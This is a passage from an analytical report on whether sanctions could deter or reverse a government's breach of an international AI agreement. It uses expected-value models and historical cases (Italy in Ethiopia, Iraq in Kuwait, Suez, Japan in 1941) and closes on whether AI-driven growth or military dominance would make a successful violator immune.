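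This calculation probably overstates how well sanctions deter, because the term (1 − *p*)*L* assumes that a violator whose project fails keeps suffering losses for ten years. Senders normally promise to lift sanctions once the target complies, and a government whose project has failed has strong reason to comply. If it gives up at the threshold date and gets immediate relief, the break-even prize falls from 59 percent of GDP to 24 percent. An offer of prompt relief therefore helps to reverse a violation but weakens deterrence, because the violator loses less if its project fails.

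### A violator that can quit at any time

The calculation above also assumes the violator makes a single two-year attempt. *Costly Peace*, a study of the American containment of Iraq, has a formula that suits an open-ended project better. In this formula, Iraq has the same chance of getting nuclear weapons in each period, and suffers a loss each period from containment, which included sanctions.

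Let *c* be the yearly cost of sanctions, *λ* the yearly chance of success and *δ* the value today of one unit received next year. If success ends the sanctions, the project is worth

(−*c* + *δλV*) / (1 − *δ*(1 − *λ*)).

The numerator combines this year's cost with this year's chance at the prize. The denominator accounts for the violator trying again each year until it succeeds. If quitting is worth nothing, the violator carries on whenever *V* exceeds *c*/(*δλ*), which is roughly the yearly cost times the average number of years to success.

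If sanctions cost 5 percent of GDP a year and the violator has a 50 percent chance of success each year, the prize has to be worth about 11 percent of GDP for the violation to be worthwhile. If the yearly chance is only 20 percent, the prize has to be worth about 26 percent. Halving the chance of success deters exactly as much as doubling the cost of the sanctions, which is useful to a sender that can't impose harsher sanctions but can lower the violator's chances by withholding chips.

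### Why impatience does not always help the violator

In the main example, raising the discount rate from 5 to 30 percent a year cuts the break-even prize from 59 to 20 percent of GDP. But these are present values, and the prize may also arrive late, in which case it would be discounted too.

Suppose the reward is a permanent increase in national income that begins at the threshold. At a 5 percent discount rate, an increase of about 3.2 percent of GDP a year is enough to justify the attempt. At 30 percent, the increase has to be about 8.8 percent. A more impatient government needs a larger increase because the sanctions start before the benefits do, and the benefits continue for decades after the sanctions end.

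Impatience makes a violation more attractive when the benefit comes all at once, for instance if leaders expect AI to protect them from an attack or a coup as soon as they have it. Anyone applying a discount rate therefore has to know what the violator wants the AI for.

### How a very large prize swamps the sanctions

A permanent gain of 3.2 percent of GDP is tiny compared with what believers in superintelligence expect. The condition can also be solved for the smallest chance of success that would justify the attempt:

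*p*\* = (*B* + *L*) / [*V* + (1 − *s*)*L*].

| Value of the prize | Chance needed if losses build up over 3 years | Chance needed if losses are immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year's GDP | 57 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 year's GDP | 33 percent | 39 percent |
| 10 years' GDP | 3.8 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 100 years' GDP | 0.4 percent | 0.5 percent |

For a prize worth half a year's output, the government has to be fairly confident of winning, and faster sanctions could change its decision. For a prize worth ten years' output, a 1 in 25 chance is enough, and making the sanctions immediate raises the required chance by less than one percentage point. Harsher sanctions don't solve the problem either, because a country can lose at most all of its output, and real sanctions rarely take more than a few percent a year, while there is no limit to the value leaders can place on dominating the world.

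The perceived prize therefore affects the conclusion more than any other input. Two well-informed governments' estimates of it could differ by a factor of a hundred, whereas the break-even prize in the earlier table varies only about tenfold across very different threats.

This result calls for caution, because by the same reasoning a government should accept almost any gamble with a small chance of an unlimited gain, and governments turn down most such gambles. The same reasoning also counts against racing if leaders fear an unlimited loss. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that a state that races has a 15 percent chance of building a superintelligence that nobody controls. If success is otherwise certain, the expected value of racing is 0.85*V* minus 0.15 times the harm from the catastrophe. If that harm is more than about 5.7 times the value of the prize, the expected value is negative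 and no sanctions are needed to deter the state from racing.

When a rival could also win, how bad a catastrophe must be to justify pausing depends on what that rival does. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that if the rival pauses, pausing is rational when the catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the rival is racing, the catastrophe must be at least about 8.9 times as bad.

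*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that the expected harm from a disaster has no effect on a state's decision to go ahead. In its model, waiting does not make the disaster less likely, since a rival may cause it anyway. The expected harm is therefore the same whether the state waits or goes ahead, so it drops out of the comparison. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back avoids retaliation, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

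A violator of a working agreement is in a different position. The other parties have stopped, so its own project may be the main source of danger, and the feared disaster therefore counts in its calculation. The disaster no longer counts if the violator suspects that the others are cheating too. Sanctions, like nuclear retaliation, always count, even if the number is small, because a state can avoid them by holding back.

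### Powell's problem of shifting power

A prize large enough to outweigh sanctions also threatens other states, which may decide to act before the violator wins it. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some division both would prefer to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) shows that they may still fight if power is about to shift, because the rising state can't commit to honoring the division once it is strong.

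Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year. A war would destroy a fifth of all future benefits and give the rest to the winner. The states are now evenly matched, but next year one of them will become strong enough to win 80 percent of the time.

If the declining state fights today, it can expect half of 80, or 40 a year. If it waits, the rising state will soon be able to expect 64 a year from a war and will not settle for less, which leaves at most 36 for the declining state. The rising state could hand over the whole 100 this year as compensation. Even then, at a discount rate of 5 percent, waiting is worth 820 to the declining state (100 now and 36 a year afterward), while fighting is worth 840 (40 a year starting now). The declining state therefore attacks, even though both sides would be better off if the rising state could bind itself to give up 45 a year forever.

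Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. The shift is the increase in what the rising state can secure by fighting. The surplus is the total value to be shared minus the combined amount the two sides could secure by fighting now. If both states are very patient and war destroys a fraction *f* of the benefits, a shift of Δ in the chance of winning leads to war when Δ(1 − *f*) is greater than *f*. If *f* is one fifth, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war.

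In an AI dispute the violator is the rising state, and a decisive strategic advantage would be about the largest shift in power imaginable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises this problem for the United States, whose adversaries may be tempted to start a preventive conflict if they expect the United States to gain powerful AI well before they do. The paper discusses ways to make an American promise of restraint believable, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI systems.

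The break-even condition left out the danger that other states will destroy the violator's project. If the violator sees a 50 percent chance of this, its chance of success in the main example drops from 50 percent to 25 percent, and the break-even prize rises from 59 percent of GDP to about 135 percent, before counting any war damage. So even if sanctions are too slow, that may not give the violator a reason to go ahead.

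Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, build on this point. They observe that most large shifts in power come from a state's own military investments, and show that if rivals can see the investment clearly, the threat of preventive war deters it. When rivals may miss it, a state is deterred if

(1 − *q*) × *δ* × gain ≤ cost of the investment,

where *q* is the chance of detection. If the gain is worth 100, the investment costs 20 and *δ* is 0.9, a 78 percent chance of detection is enough.

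Sanctions are weaker than force in this comparison because they let the violator keep its gain. Suppose detection brings only sanctions worth 40. Even if detection is certain, the state spends 20 on the investment and loses 40 to sanctions for a gain worth 90 today, so it still violates. Better monitoring can make up for a weak response only when the response takes away the gain.

Sanctions can still help prevent a war by slowing the shift in power. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, argue that sanctions can smooth changes in power that would otherwise provoke an attack. In the example above, a one-year delay is enough. The declining state could then receive 100 for two years before dropping to 36, a stream worth 881, which is more than the 840 it expects from fighting. The sanctions would prevent war without changing the rising state's aims. Peace Science Digest's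 *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* summarizes the finding as favoring moderate sanctions, since weak or overly destructive ones can make war more likely.

In a separate study of nuclear programs, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely in between. The threat of sanctions backs the early deals, while the threat of immediate conflict backs the late ones. Late deals also have to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep working. A sender that relies on sanctions against an AI project should therefore avoid suggesting that it will offer better terms later.

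In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell questions how often his condition applies. He concedes that it seems to require a very large shift in power, and that states can often offset a rival's gains by spending more on their own power. Rivals with their own chips and laboratories could similarly respond by restarting their AI programs, but they would have to notice the shift first. Gan notes that a shift that builds up during an AI pause, unlike those Powell studied, would not show in the visible capability gap.

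## Checking the method against past races

The calculations in the last section used invented inputs. This section uses real dates from four cases in which a government tried to reach its goal before economic pressure could stop it: Italy in Ethiopia, Iraq in Kuwait, Britain at Suez, and Japan in 1941. All four governments wanted territory, so conquest or control replaces the AI threshold, but the comparison is otherwise the same.

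These cases also include forecasts that can be checked against what happened. In three of them, officials at the time estimated how many months or years the pressure would take to work. In the fourth, a finance minister counted on a rescue that came only once his government gave in.

### Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy began shipping troops and equipment to its East African colonies in January 1935 and invaded Ethiopia on October 3. Its army entered the capital, Addis Ababa, on May 5, 1936, so the breakout time, measured from the invasion, was seven months.

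The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had sanctions in force by November 18, about six weeks after the invasion. Its members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also stopped selling it certain war materials, but Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* notes that the list left out oil, coal, iron and steel.

By April 1936 the sanctions had roughly halved Italy's trade, according to League figures in a contemporary newspaper report, *Effects of Sanctions*. Ristuccia nonetheless finds that they had little or no effect on the war. If Italy's losses had followed the schedule in the last section, rising to 5 percent of output over three years, they would have totaled less than 0.2 percent of a year's output by the time Addis Ababa fell. On that schedule, the six-week delay would have cut the penalty by almost 40 percent. The real losses probably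 mounted faster, but that still left less than six months for them to change Mussolini's mind.

The League chose gradual measures partly because most observers expected the war to last more than a year, which would leave time for harsher sanctions if mild ones failed. British and French leaders also feared that severe sanctions would lead to war with Italy, which they wanted as a partner against Germany. The plan depended on an estimate of the breakout time that turned out to be much too long.

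On November 2 its members considered adding oil but put off the decision, and in January they dropped the idea as probably ineffective. A committee of experts reconsidered it in February and concluded that an oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective if every country applied it. The next table adds that delay to three possible starting dates.

| Start of a worldwide oil embargo | Fully effective | Compared with the fall of Addis Ababa |
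|---|---|---|
| November 18, 1935, with the other sanctions | Mid-February to early March 1936 | 2 to 2.5 months before |
| February 12, 1936, when the experts finished | Mid to late May | 1 to 3 weeks after |
| March 2, 1936, when Britain's foreign secretary proposed it | Early to mid-June | 4 to 6 weeks after |

Opposition in the British and French cabinets blocked the March proposal. On April 6, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, was still telling Parliament that one League committee had to wait for another's results (Hansard, 1936). The Ethiopian emperor left his capital less than four weeks later.

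An earlier start would have helped only if the United States, which did not belong to the League, had cooperated. The American consul in Geneva summarized the experts' report for Washington in *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*. The experts thought an embargo would be effective if the United States limited its exports to Italy to their pre-1935 level. If League members acted alone, the embargo would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to buy. American exports to Italy had already risen sharply in the previous few months.

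The experts' figures also suggest that the army could have kept fighting long after the rest of Italy ran short. Italy used about 3.5 million tons of oil in 1935, or roughly 290,000 tons a month, and the war in Africa took only 20,000 to 30,000 tons of that monthly total. Italy had at least 700,000 to 800,000 tons in stock, which would have lasted 23 to 40 months if the government had reserved it all for the campaign. This is one reason Ristuccia doubts that any economic measure could have changed the military result, with the probable exception of closing the Suez Canal to Italian ships.

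Mussolini, however, told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia "within a week", according to the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter. That is hard to reconcile with Italy's oil stocks, but Mussolini does seem to have feared an embargo at the time. *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* reports that his representative at the League later described him as extremely nervous about it, and that Mussolini warned France in November 1935 that he would regard it as an unfriendly act. A threat to cut off oil might therefore have had some deterrent value before the invasion, even if an embargo would have worked too slowly to stop the army.

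Ristuccia's conclusion about oil changed between drafts. The working paper finds that a League embargo on crude oil would have failed without American help. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), finds that an embargo could have succeeded if it had also covered fuel oil and refinery residues and the United States had simply held its exports to peacetime levels. Both versions find that Italian industry could have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept selling coal. The working paper estimates a coal shortfall of 22 percent over the eight months of sanctions, much of which Italy could have covered by heating fewer buildings.

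The long public debate also gave Italy time to prepare. Between June and November 1935, wholesale prices of oil products in Italy rose about 41 percent because people expected an embargo. In October the government took over oil imports and distribution, then kept prices high to reduce consumption.

### Iraq in Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq had already overrun Kuwait when the UN imposed its embargo, four days after the invasion. To succeed from then on, Iraq had to hold Kuwait until the coalition against it gave up.

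The embargo hurt the Iraqi economy quickly. On December 5, 1990, four months into the embargo, CIA director William Webster told the House Armed Services Committee (1990) that it had stopped more than 90 percent of Iraq's imports and exports. Iraq was losing about $1.5 billion a month in foreign earnings. The open-market price of a 50-kilogram bag of sugar had risen from $32 in August to $580 in November. Oil exports had provided roughly half of Iraq's national income, so losses must have passed the working threshold of 5 percent of output within weeks.

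The army suffered much less. Webster expected Iraq's ground and air forces to stay near their current readiness for as long as nine months if there was no fighting. That would have taken them to September 1991, 13 months after the embargo began. The air force would have trouble sooner because it depended on foreign parts and technicians, but it could keep flying at its current rate for three to six months. Webster also expected Iraq to nearly run out of usable foreign exchange by the spring, when probably only energy plants and some military industries would still be working.

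He would not predict when, or whether, this would change Saddam Hussein's mind. Saddam apparently believed he could outlast the coalition, and Iraqis had lived through much worse in the eight-year war with Iran. Witnesses who had testified the day before generally agreed that sanctions alone would not force Iraq out. They thought sanctions combined with diplomacy and a believable military threat had some chance of working, but could take a year or longer.

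When Congress debated going to war in January, both sides used the CIA's figures. Webster now wrote that Iraq's infantry and artillery would not weaken substantially over the next six to twelve months, even if the sanctions held. Senator Sam Nunn replied that the same data showed the sanctions were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Embargo Debated*. Both sides could cite Webster's letter because it described sanctions that were certainly hurting Iraq's economy but showed no sign of changing its policy.

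Hufbauer, whose collection of cases is described in the section on duration, told the newspaper that none of the 115 earlier embargoes his team had studied had strangled an economy so effectively. His team estimated that Iraq's economy could eventually shrink by as much as half, while successful embargoes had cost their targets' economies only 2 to 3 percent on average. That average comes mostly from disputes over smaller matters, whereas Saddam had staked his rule on keeping Kuwait, so the comparison made Iraq look like an easier case than it was.

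The coalition also had limited time to act. One witness warned that if Iraq was still in Kuwait after a year, the United States and its allies would find it hard to use force. Hufbauer thought any embargo would erode, and said the military buildup had put President Bush's prestige at stake. The coalition began bombing on January 17, 1991, less than six months after the embargo started, and had driven Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February.

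The war ended the test of the embargo, so nobody can know whether another six months would have been enough. Later events give the pessimists some support. Iraq remained under severe sanctions until 2003, and Saddam stayed in power throughout, although after the war the UN wanted him to give up weapons programs rather than territory.

While the embargo was in force, Iraq was also trying to build a nuclear weapon. Soon after invading Kuwait, it had started a crash program to make one bomb by about April 1991. Its own enrichment plants were still far from producing enough material, so it planned to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel. IAEA inspectors checked that fuel only about twice a year, which left Iraq several months to use it between visits. The inspectors learned the details in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons program, defected to Jordan.

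The bombing in January stopped the work, and after the war inspectors accounted for the fuel. Iraq would probably have missed its deadline anyway, since it had not finished designing a weapon. But the crisis had led it to abandon a slow secret route for a faster one that used declared material. A July 1990 estimate of breakout time based on the enrichment plants would have missed this shortcut. A government that broke an AI agreement might likewise switch from a small hidden project to its declared data centers once it expected punishment.

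### Britain at Suez, 1956

In July 1956, Egypt took over the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France planned with Israel to retake the canal by force. Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai Peninsula on October 29, and Britain and France began their own attack two days later. The United States opposed the operation, and on November 2 the UN General Assembly called for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Britain accepted a ceasefire on November 6, before it had taken control of the whole canal.

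Washington did not need to impose sanctions in the usual sense, because Britain needed its help. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that Britain had promised to keep the pound at $2.80 and had to spend dollar reserves whenever investors sold pounds. The Bank of England tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve. It assumed that if reserves fell below this floor, markets would expect a devaluation and more investors would sell.

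Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, had expected American support after sounding out his US counterpart, George Humphrey, in September, although Humphrey had promised nothing. Once the invasion began, Humphrey refused to help until Britain complied with the UN, and the United States blocked a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

The role of money in the ceasefire is not entirely clear. According to several ministers' memoirs and biographies, Macmillan decided the matter by telling the Cabinet on November 6 that Britain had lost £100 million ($280 million) of its reserves in a week. Kunz (1990) found that the true figure was $85 million. Macmillan also said that the US central bank was dumping pounds in New York, but official American holdings had hardly changed. Only his statement about the IMF loan was accurate.

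The difference mattered because Britain's reserves were close to the floor. Macmillan's £100 million ($280 million) was about an eighth of the reserves, which implies a total of roughly $2.24 billion, or $240 million above the floor. Losing $280 million in a week would already have taken Britain below it. At the true rate of $85 million a week, ministers still had about three weeks before reserves reached the floor.

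Kunz concludes that Macmillan knowingly misled his colleagues and that the false figure was crucial to their decision. Boughton puts less weight on the meeting and attributes the ceasefire to combined financial and diplomatic pressure. Other historians deny that Macmillan lied about the reserves and believe that American hostility in general ended the operation. Ministers also faced threats from the Soviet Union, condemnation at the UN and the prospect of paying scarce dollars for oil while the canal was closed. It is therefore safer to say that fear of a financial crisis contributed to the ceasefire than that a crisis caused it.

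The evidence is stronger for the withdrawal four weeks later. Macmillan thought that a ceasefire would satisfy Washington and let British troops stay in Egypt, but American officials insisted that they leave. The real run on the pound came in November, after the ceasefire. Losses reached $200 million by November 16. In a telegram published in The National Archives' *Suez and the United States*, Macmillan told Humphrey on November 22 that the trend had become much worse since the intervention. On December 4 he would have to announce that reserves had fallen below the floor.

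On December 3, the British government said it would withdraw its troops, and Humphrey agreed to an IMF package of $1.3 billion. Macmillan could therefore announce the rescue together with the loss, which Time reported as $279 million for the month. Britain had changed its policy five weeks after the invasion of Sinai.

This case shows a weakness in measuring serious pain by lost output. Britain was selling more abroad than it bought, and its economy was not shrinking. It suffered no serious pain by the 5 percent threshold, yet its government gave in to pressure that this measure misses.

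The Suez crisis also shows that pressure can reverse an act it failed to deter. The American response was powerful, but it did not deter Britain because Macmillan did not expect it. If Humphrey had told him plainly in September that an invasion would cut off Britain's access to dollars, the Cabinet might have decided differently.

### Japan in 1941

By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and depended on foreign oil. On July 25 its troops moved into southern Indochina, from which they could attack the British and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia. The next day President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch supported the freeze, which officials in Washington soon turned into a complete ban on oil. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) estimates that Japan lost 80 percent of its oil supply.

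Japan's leaders quickly received estimates of how long they could last. Morton reports in *Japan's Decision for War* that the head of the government's Planning Board expected Japan to collapse within two years because of the blockade. The navy's chief of staff told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for 18 months of war. By September 12 the war minister was telling students to economize because fuel was limited, according to a document described by JACAR, a Japanese archive.

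These estimates led some leaders to favor concessions. The navy's chief advised leaving the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with Washington. The prime minister, Konoye, asked for a meeting with Roosevelt. But the army and its allies argued that Japan should fight while it still had enough oil. The two sides compromised by negotiating with Washington until a deadline, which they moved several times.

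| Date in 1941 | What Japan's leaders decided or demanded |
|---|---|
| September 6 | Prepare for war by the end of October; choose war if talks show no hope by early October |
| September 24 | The army and navy chiefs ask for a decision by October 15 |
| November 5 | Reach a settlement by November 25 (later extended to November 29) or fight |
| December 1 | Go to war |

The talks failed mainly because the United States wanted Japanese troops to leave China and Japan's war minister, General Tojo, refused. Tojo replaced Konoye in October. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to American interference in its dealings with China, but Washington considered these terms close to surrender. American commanders favored a temporary agreement that would give them time to strengthen the Philippines. Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped the idea after protests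 from China.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, four and a half months after the freeze and well over a year before its planners expected the economy to collapse. By March 1942 it had conquered the Dutch East Indies and their oil fields. Judged only by timing, Japan easily beat the embargo, although it went on to lose the war.

Japan's ambitions predated the freeze. In December 1940 the army ordered three divisions to train for tropical operations, and in January 1941 Admiral Yamamoto began planning the attack on Pearl Harbor. On July 2, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and America. They were still reluctant to start that war, but the oil cut-off meant they could not delay the decision for long. Record concludes that the cut-off provoked Japan instead of deterring it.

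Oil was one reason for haste, but the chiefs of staff also worried about the weather, the time needed to mobilize and a possible Soviet attack in Manchuria if they delayed. American forces in the Philippines were growing too. The embargo probably brought the war forward, but nobody can say by how much.

### How a deadline can hasten the forbidden act

The historian Nicholas Mulder attributes several decisions of this period to "temporal claustrophobia", a term he borrows from Christopher Clark, also a historian. A government feels it when its prospects are poor and getting worse, so that acting now looks better than waiting. Mulder says in an interview with Schneider, *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, that the loss of oil set off the final stage of temporal claustrophobia in Japan.

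Suppose a government values victory at 100, an acceptable deal at 30, giving in at −20 and defeat at −50. If the government has a 40 percent chance of winning by attacking today, an attack is worth 10 (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50).

If its chance of winning will stay the same, the government loses nothing by negotiating first, because it can still attack if the talks fail. But suppose an embargo will cut that chance to 20 percent in six months. An attack will then be worth −20, no better than giving in. If *q* is the chance that the talks succeed, waiting is worth

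30*q* − 20(1 − *q*) = 50*q* − 20,

which is more than 10 only if *q* is above 60 percent. The embargo has made a government that would have waited attack at once, unless it is fairly confident of a deal.

The sender can change this in two ways. It can offer a better deal. If the deal is worth 60 instead of 30, waiting is better whenever the talks have more than a 37.5 percent chance of succeeding. It can also make an immediate attack less likely to work. If the chance of winning today is 25 percent instead of 40, an attack is worth −12.5, and a 15 percent chance of a deal is enough to justify waiting.

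Britain and Japan both faced a deadline but responded differently, partly because their options differed. Britain's reserves were running out, but by withdrawing it could end the crisis and receive a $1.3 billion rescue. Continuing the operation would not have brought in any dollars. Japan could end the embargo only by giving up territory its army had fought over for years, whereas a successful attack would provide the oil it needed. A deadline therefore hastens whichever option looks best to the target, so the sender needs to know which option that is before setting a deadline.

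Sanctions can also hurry governments that are not their target. Mulder says that in December 1935, weeks after the League acted against Italy, German defense planners began to discuss how to withstand similar sanctions. The Four Year Plan that followed aimed to make Germany independent of foreign fuel within 18 months and ready for a war of conquest within four years. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Mulder said that the threat of sanctions sped up the timetable of the aggressive powers. But Germany was already rearming on a vast scale, and he considers war with the Nazi government probably inevitable at some point. The case is therefore better evidence that sanctions shaped German planning than that they caused the war.

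Iraq's crash program fits the same pattern, though its leaders had more reason to fear an attack than an embargo. They wanted a bomb before the coalition was ready to fight.

For a government that has broken an AI agreement, hurrying could mean starting a large training run before its chips become outdated, or skipping safety tests. Mulder compares the American, British and Dutch oil embargo with current restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, though he says the situation is not yet the same. Unlike oil, chips are not used up when they run, so a country that can't buy new ones falls behind gradually and doesn't run out on a fixed date. The pressure to act immediately should therefore be weaker than it was in Japan, unless the government believes it is already close to the threshold.

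### What the four cases teach

The table sets the forecasts beside the results.

| Case | Target's goal and time taken | Start of pressure | Expected time to serious pain | Actual time to serious pain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | Conquer Ethiopia: 7 months | 6 weeks after the invasion | 3 to 3.5 months for a worldwide oil embargo, never imposed | Trade halved within 5 months; army little affected | Italy won, and the League ended sanctions in July 1936 |
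| Iraq, 1990–91 | Take Kuwait: about 2 days; then keep it | 4 days after the invasion | Army ready for up to 13 months from the start of the embargo; a year or more to force withdrawal | Weeks for the economy; army little affected before the war | A military coalition drove Iraq out after 7 months |
| Britain, 1956 | Retake the Suez Canal: not achieved | Within days of the invasion | None, because Macmillan expected American help | Financial crisis in about 4 weeks, with no recession | Ceasefire after 8 days, withdrawal announced after 5 weeks |
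| Japan, 1941 | Seize Southeast Asia's oil: 3 months from the first attack | 1 day after the move into southern Indochina | 18 months of oil for war; collapse within 2 years | Not reached before Japan attacked | Japan attacked after 4.5 months |

How quickly a target responded depended on how soon it would run out of something it could not do without. Dividing its usable stock by its net monthly loss gives a rough estimate of that time. Britain had about three weeks before it reached its reserve floor, and Japan had enough oil for 18 months of war. The size of the target's economy, or even of its losses, made little difference. Iraq lost far more of its output than Britain but held on for longer.

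This calculation has to apply to the part of the state doing the forbidden work. Civilian Italy had about three months of oil, but the army in Africa could have had two years or more. In Iraq, factories closed within months while the army still had ammunition and spare parts. Governments under sanctions usually supply their most important projects first. If an AI project ranks as highly as an army, general shortages may reach it last.

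Senders lost time they could not recover when they began with partial sanctions. The League put off an oil embargo, and the war ended before the League imposed one. Washington tightened its restrictions on Japan in steps from 1938, while Japan stockpiled oil and other materials. But the full cut-off of 1941 led to war within months, so severity alone is not enough. The British case suggests that fast pressure works best when the target can end it by giving up little and has nothing to gain by continuing.

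The cases also show how unreliable estimates of breakout time can be. The League expected a long war in Ethiopia and got a short one. Anyone who judged Iraq's nuclear program by its enrichment plants would have overlooked the reactor fuel. Both errors make the response window look longer than it is, which is more dangerous for a sender that relies on slow sanctions than underestimating it.

Four chosen cases can't establish how often economic pressure works in time. Pressure succeeded in only one of them, and even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 80 percent. These cases weren't chosen at random, and like Hufbauer's collection, they leave out threats that worked. Bunk's *The Economic Weapon*, an extract from an essay by Mulder, describes two such threats. In 1921 the League threatened a blockade and Yugoslavia stopped its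 advance into Albania, and in 1925 a similar warning ended Greece's border war with Bulgaria. Both targets were much weaker than Italy. Mulder also told Schneider that British and American limits on oil for Franco's Spain in 1940 worked very well, and that this success made Washington too confident about Japan.

War interrupted the embargoes on Iraq and Japan, two of the four cases, so their results don't show what the embargoes would have achieved if they had continued. Every case also involved military force or the threat of it, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of economic pressure. And all four governments were fighting over territory, which is much easier to give back than knowledge of how to build a more capable AI system.

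## Checking whether success would end the punishment

Once a violator has built the AI it wanted, other states must decide whether to keep punishing it. The four-premise argument assumes that the punishment ends or stops mattering at that point. Slowness is so damaging because of this immunity premise. The sanctions in the earlier example cost 3.3 percent of a year's output if they end at a two-year threshold, but 52.5 percent if they last ten years longer.

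The premise could come true in three ways. AI could make the violator's economy grow so fast that the losses hardly matter, or give the violator the means to force the senders to stop. The senders could also accept what they cannot undo, even if the AI turned out to be disappointing.

Some writers take immunity for granted. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets the value of coming second at about zero because it assumes the winner would dominate everywhere. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

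### Growing out of the losses

A fast-growing economy can make up a 5 percent loss quickly. If AI raised growth by 3 percentage points a year, the violator would be back on its old path in a little under two years. If AI raised growth by 30 points, recovery would take two or three months.

Sanctions that take 5 percent of output will still take 5 percent after the economy grows. The prize, *V*, already includes that growth, so an analyst who also uses it to lower *s*, the share of later losses that survives success, counts it twice. Growth does shrink a penalty of a fixed sum relative to the economy. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that sums that are very large today might seem trivial to a country with powerful AI. A freeze of $300 billion, roughly what Russia lost access to in 2022, equals 1.5 percent of a $20 trillion economy, but only 0.15 percent after tenfold growth. Leaders may also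 mind a given percentage loss less when their people are much richer.

Trade affects how fast the growth comes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a simple model in which a trading bloc's growth rate is proportional to its output. If *Y*₀ is a bloc's starting output and *k* a constant, its output after *t* years is

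*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Suppose a country with 25 percent of world output is cut off from everyone else and initially grows at 5 percent a year. The rest of the world, with three times the output, initially grows at 15 percent. After five years, the isolated country's output has grown by a third and the rest of the world's has quadrupled, so the isolated country's share has fallen from 25 percent to 10. In this model, an isolated country pulls ahead only if it begins with more than half of world output.

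In the model, everyone gets the new technology at once. This makes the senders look stronger than they would be, since a successful violator would have better AI than they do. Forethought thinks a leader could reach more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. But no country can make advanced chips alone, and in one of Forethought's examples a sudden end to trade initially cuts output to a third of its previous level. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

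Estimates of how soon factories could multiply vary widely. *The industrial explosion* argues that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

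A short payback period gives companies a reason to buy robots, but production limits how many they can get. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years and cannot rise far above that trend until new factories open. A shortage of one precision part, the reducer, currently limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times what companies make now. Working around the clock, that many robots would do the work of about 2 million people. China, for comparison, has more than 700 million workers. A violator under sanctions might have to make the parts itself, and better farming methods would not produce more food until the next harvest.

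Selling software would bring in money sooner. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant imagines a small state with a six-month lead selling drugs, games and consulting abroad and spending the income on minerals for its robot factories. Sanctions would forbid this trade. The participant allows that a very strong embargo might stop the state, though even that might fail if the state needed few outside materials to get started. If a violator did need such materials, growth would probably take years to make its losses bearable.

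### Forcing the senders to stop

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would also overturn nuclear deterrence. Subnuclear dominance might be enough to break a coalition of middle powers that had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, especially if the violator threatened its members one at a time. A violator would probably need much more against the United States, China or Russia.

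In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon explains that the violator would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. For a first strike, the violator would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The other side could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide small bombs in the violator's territory. In his review for IAPS, Oscar Delaney likewise doubts that an early superintelligence could disable every weapon, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive.

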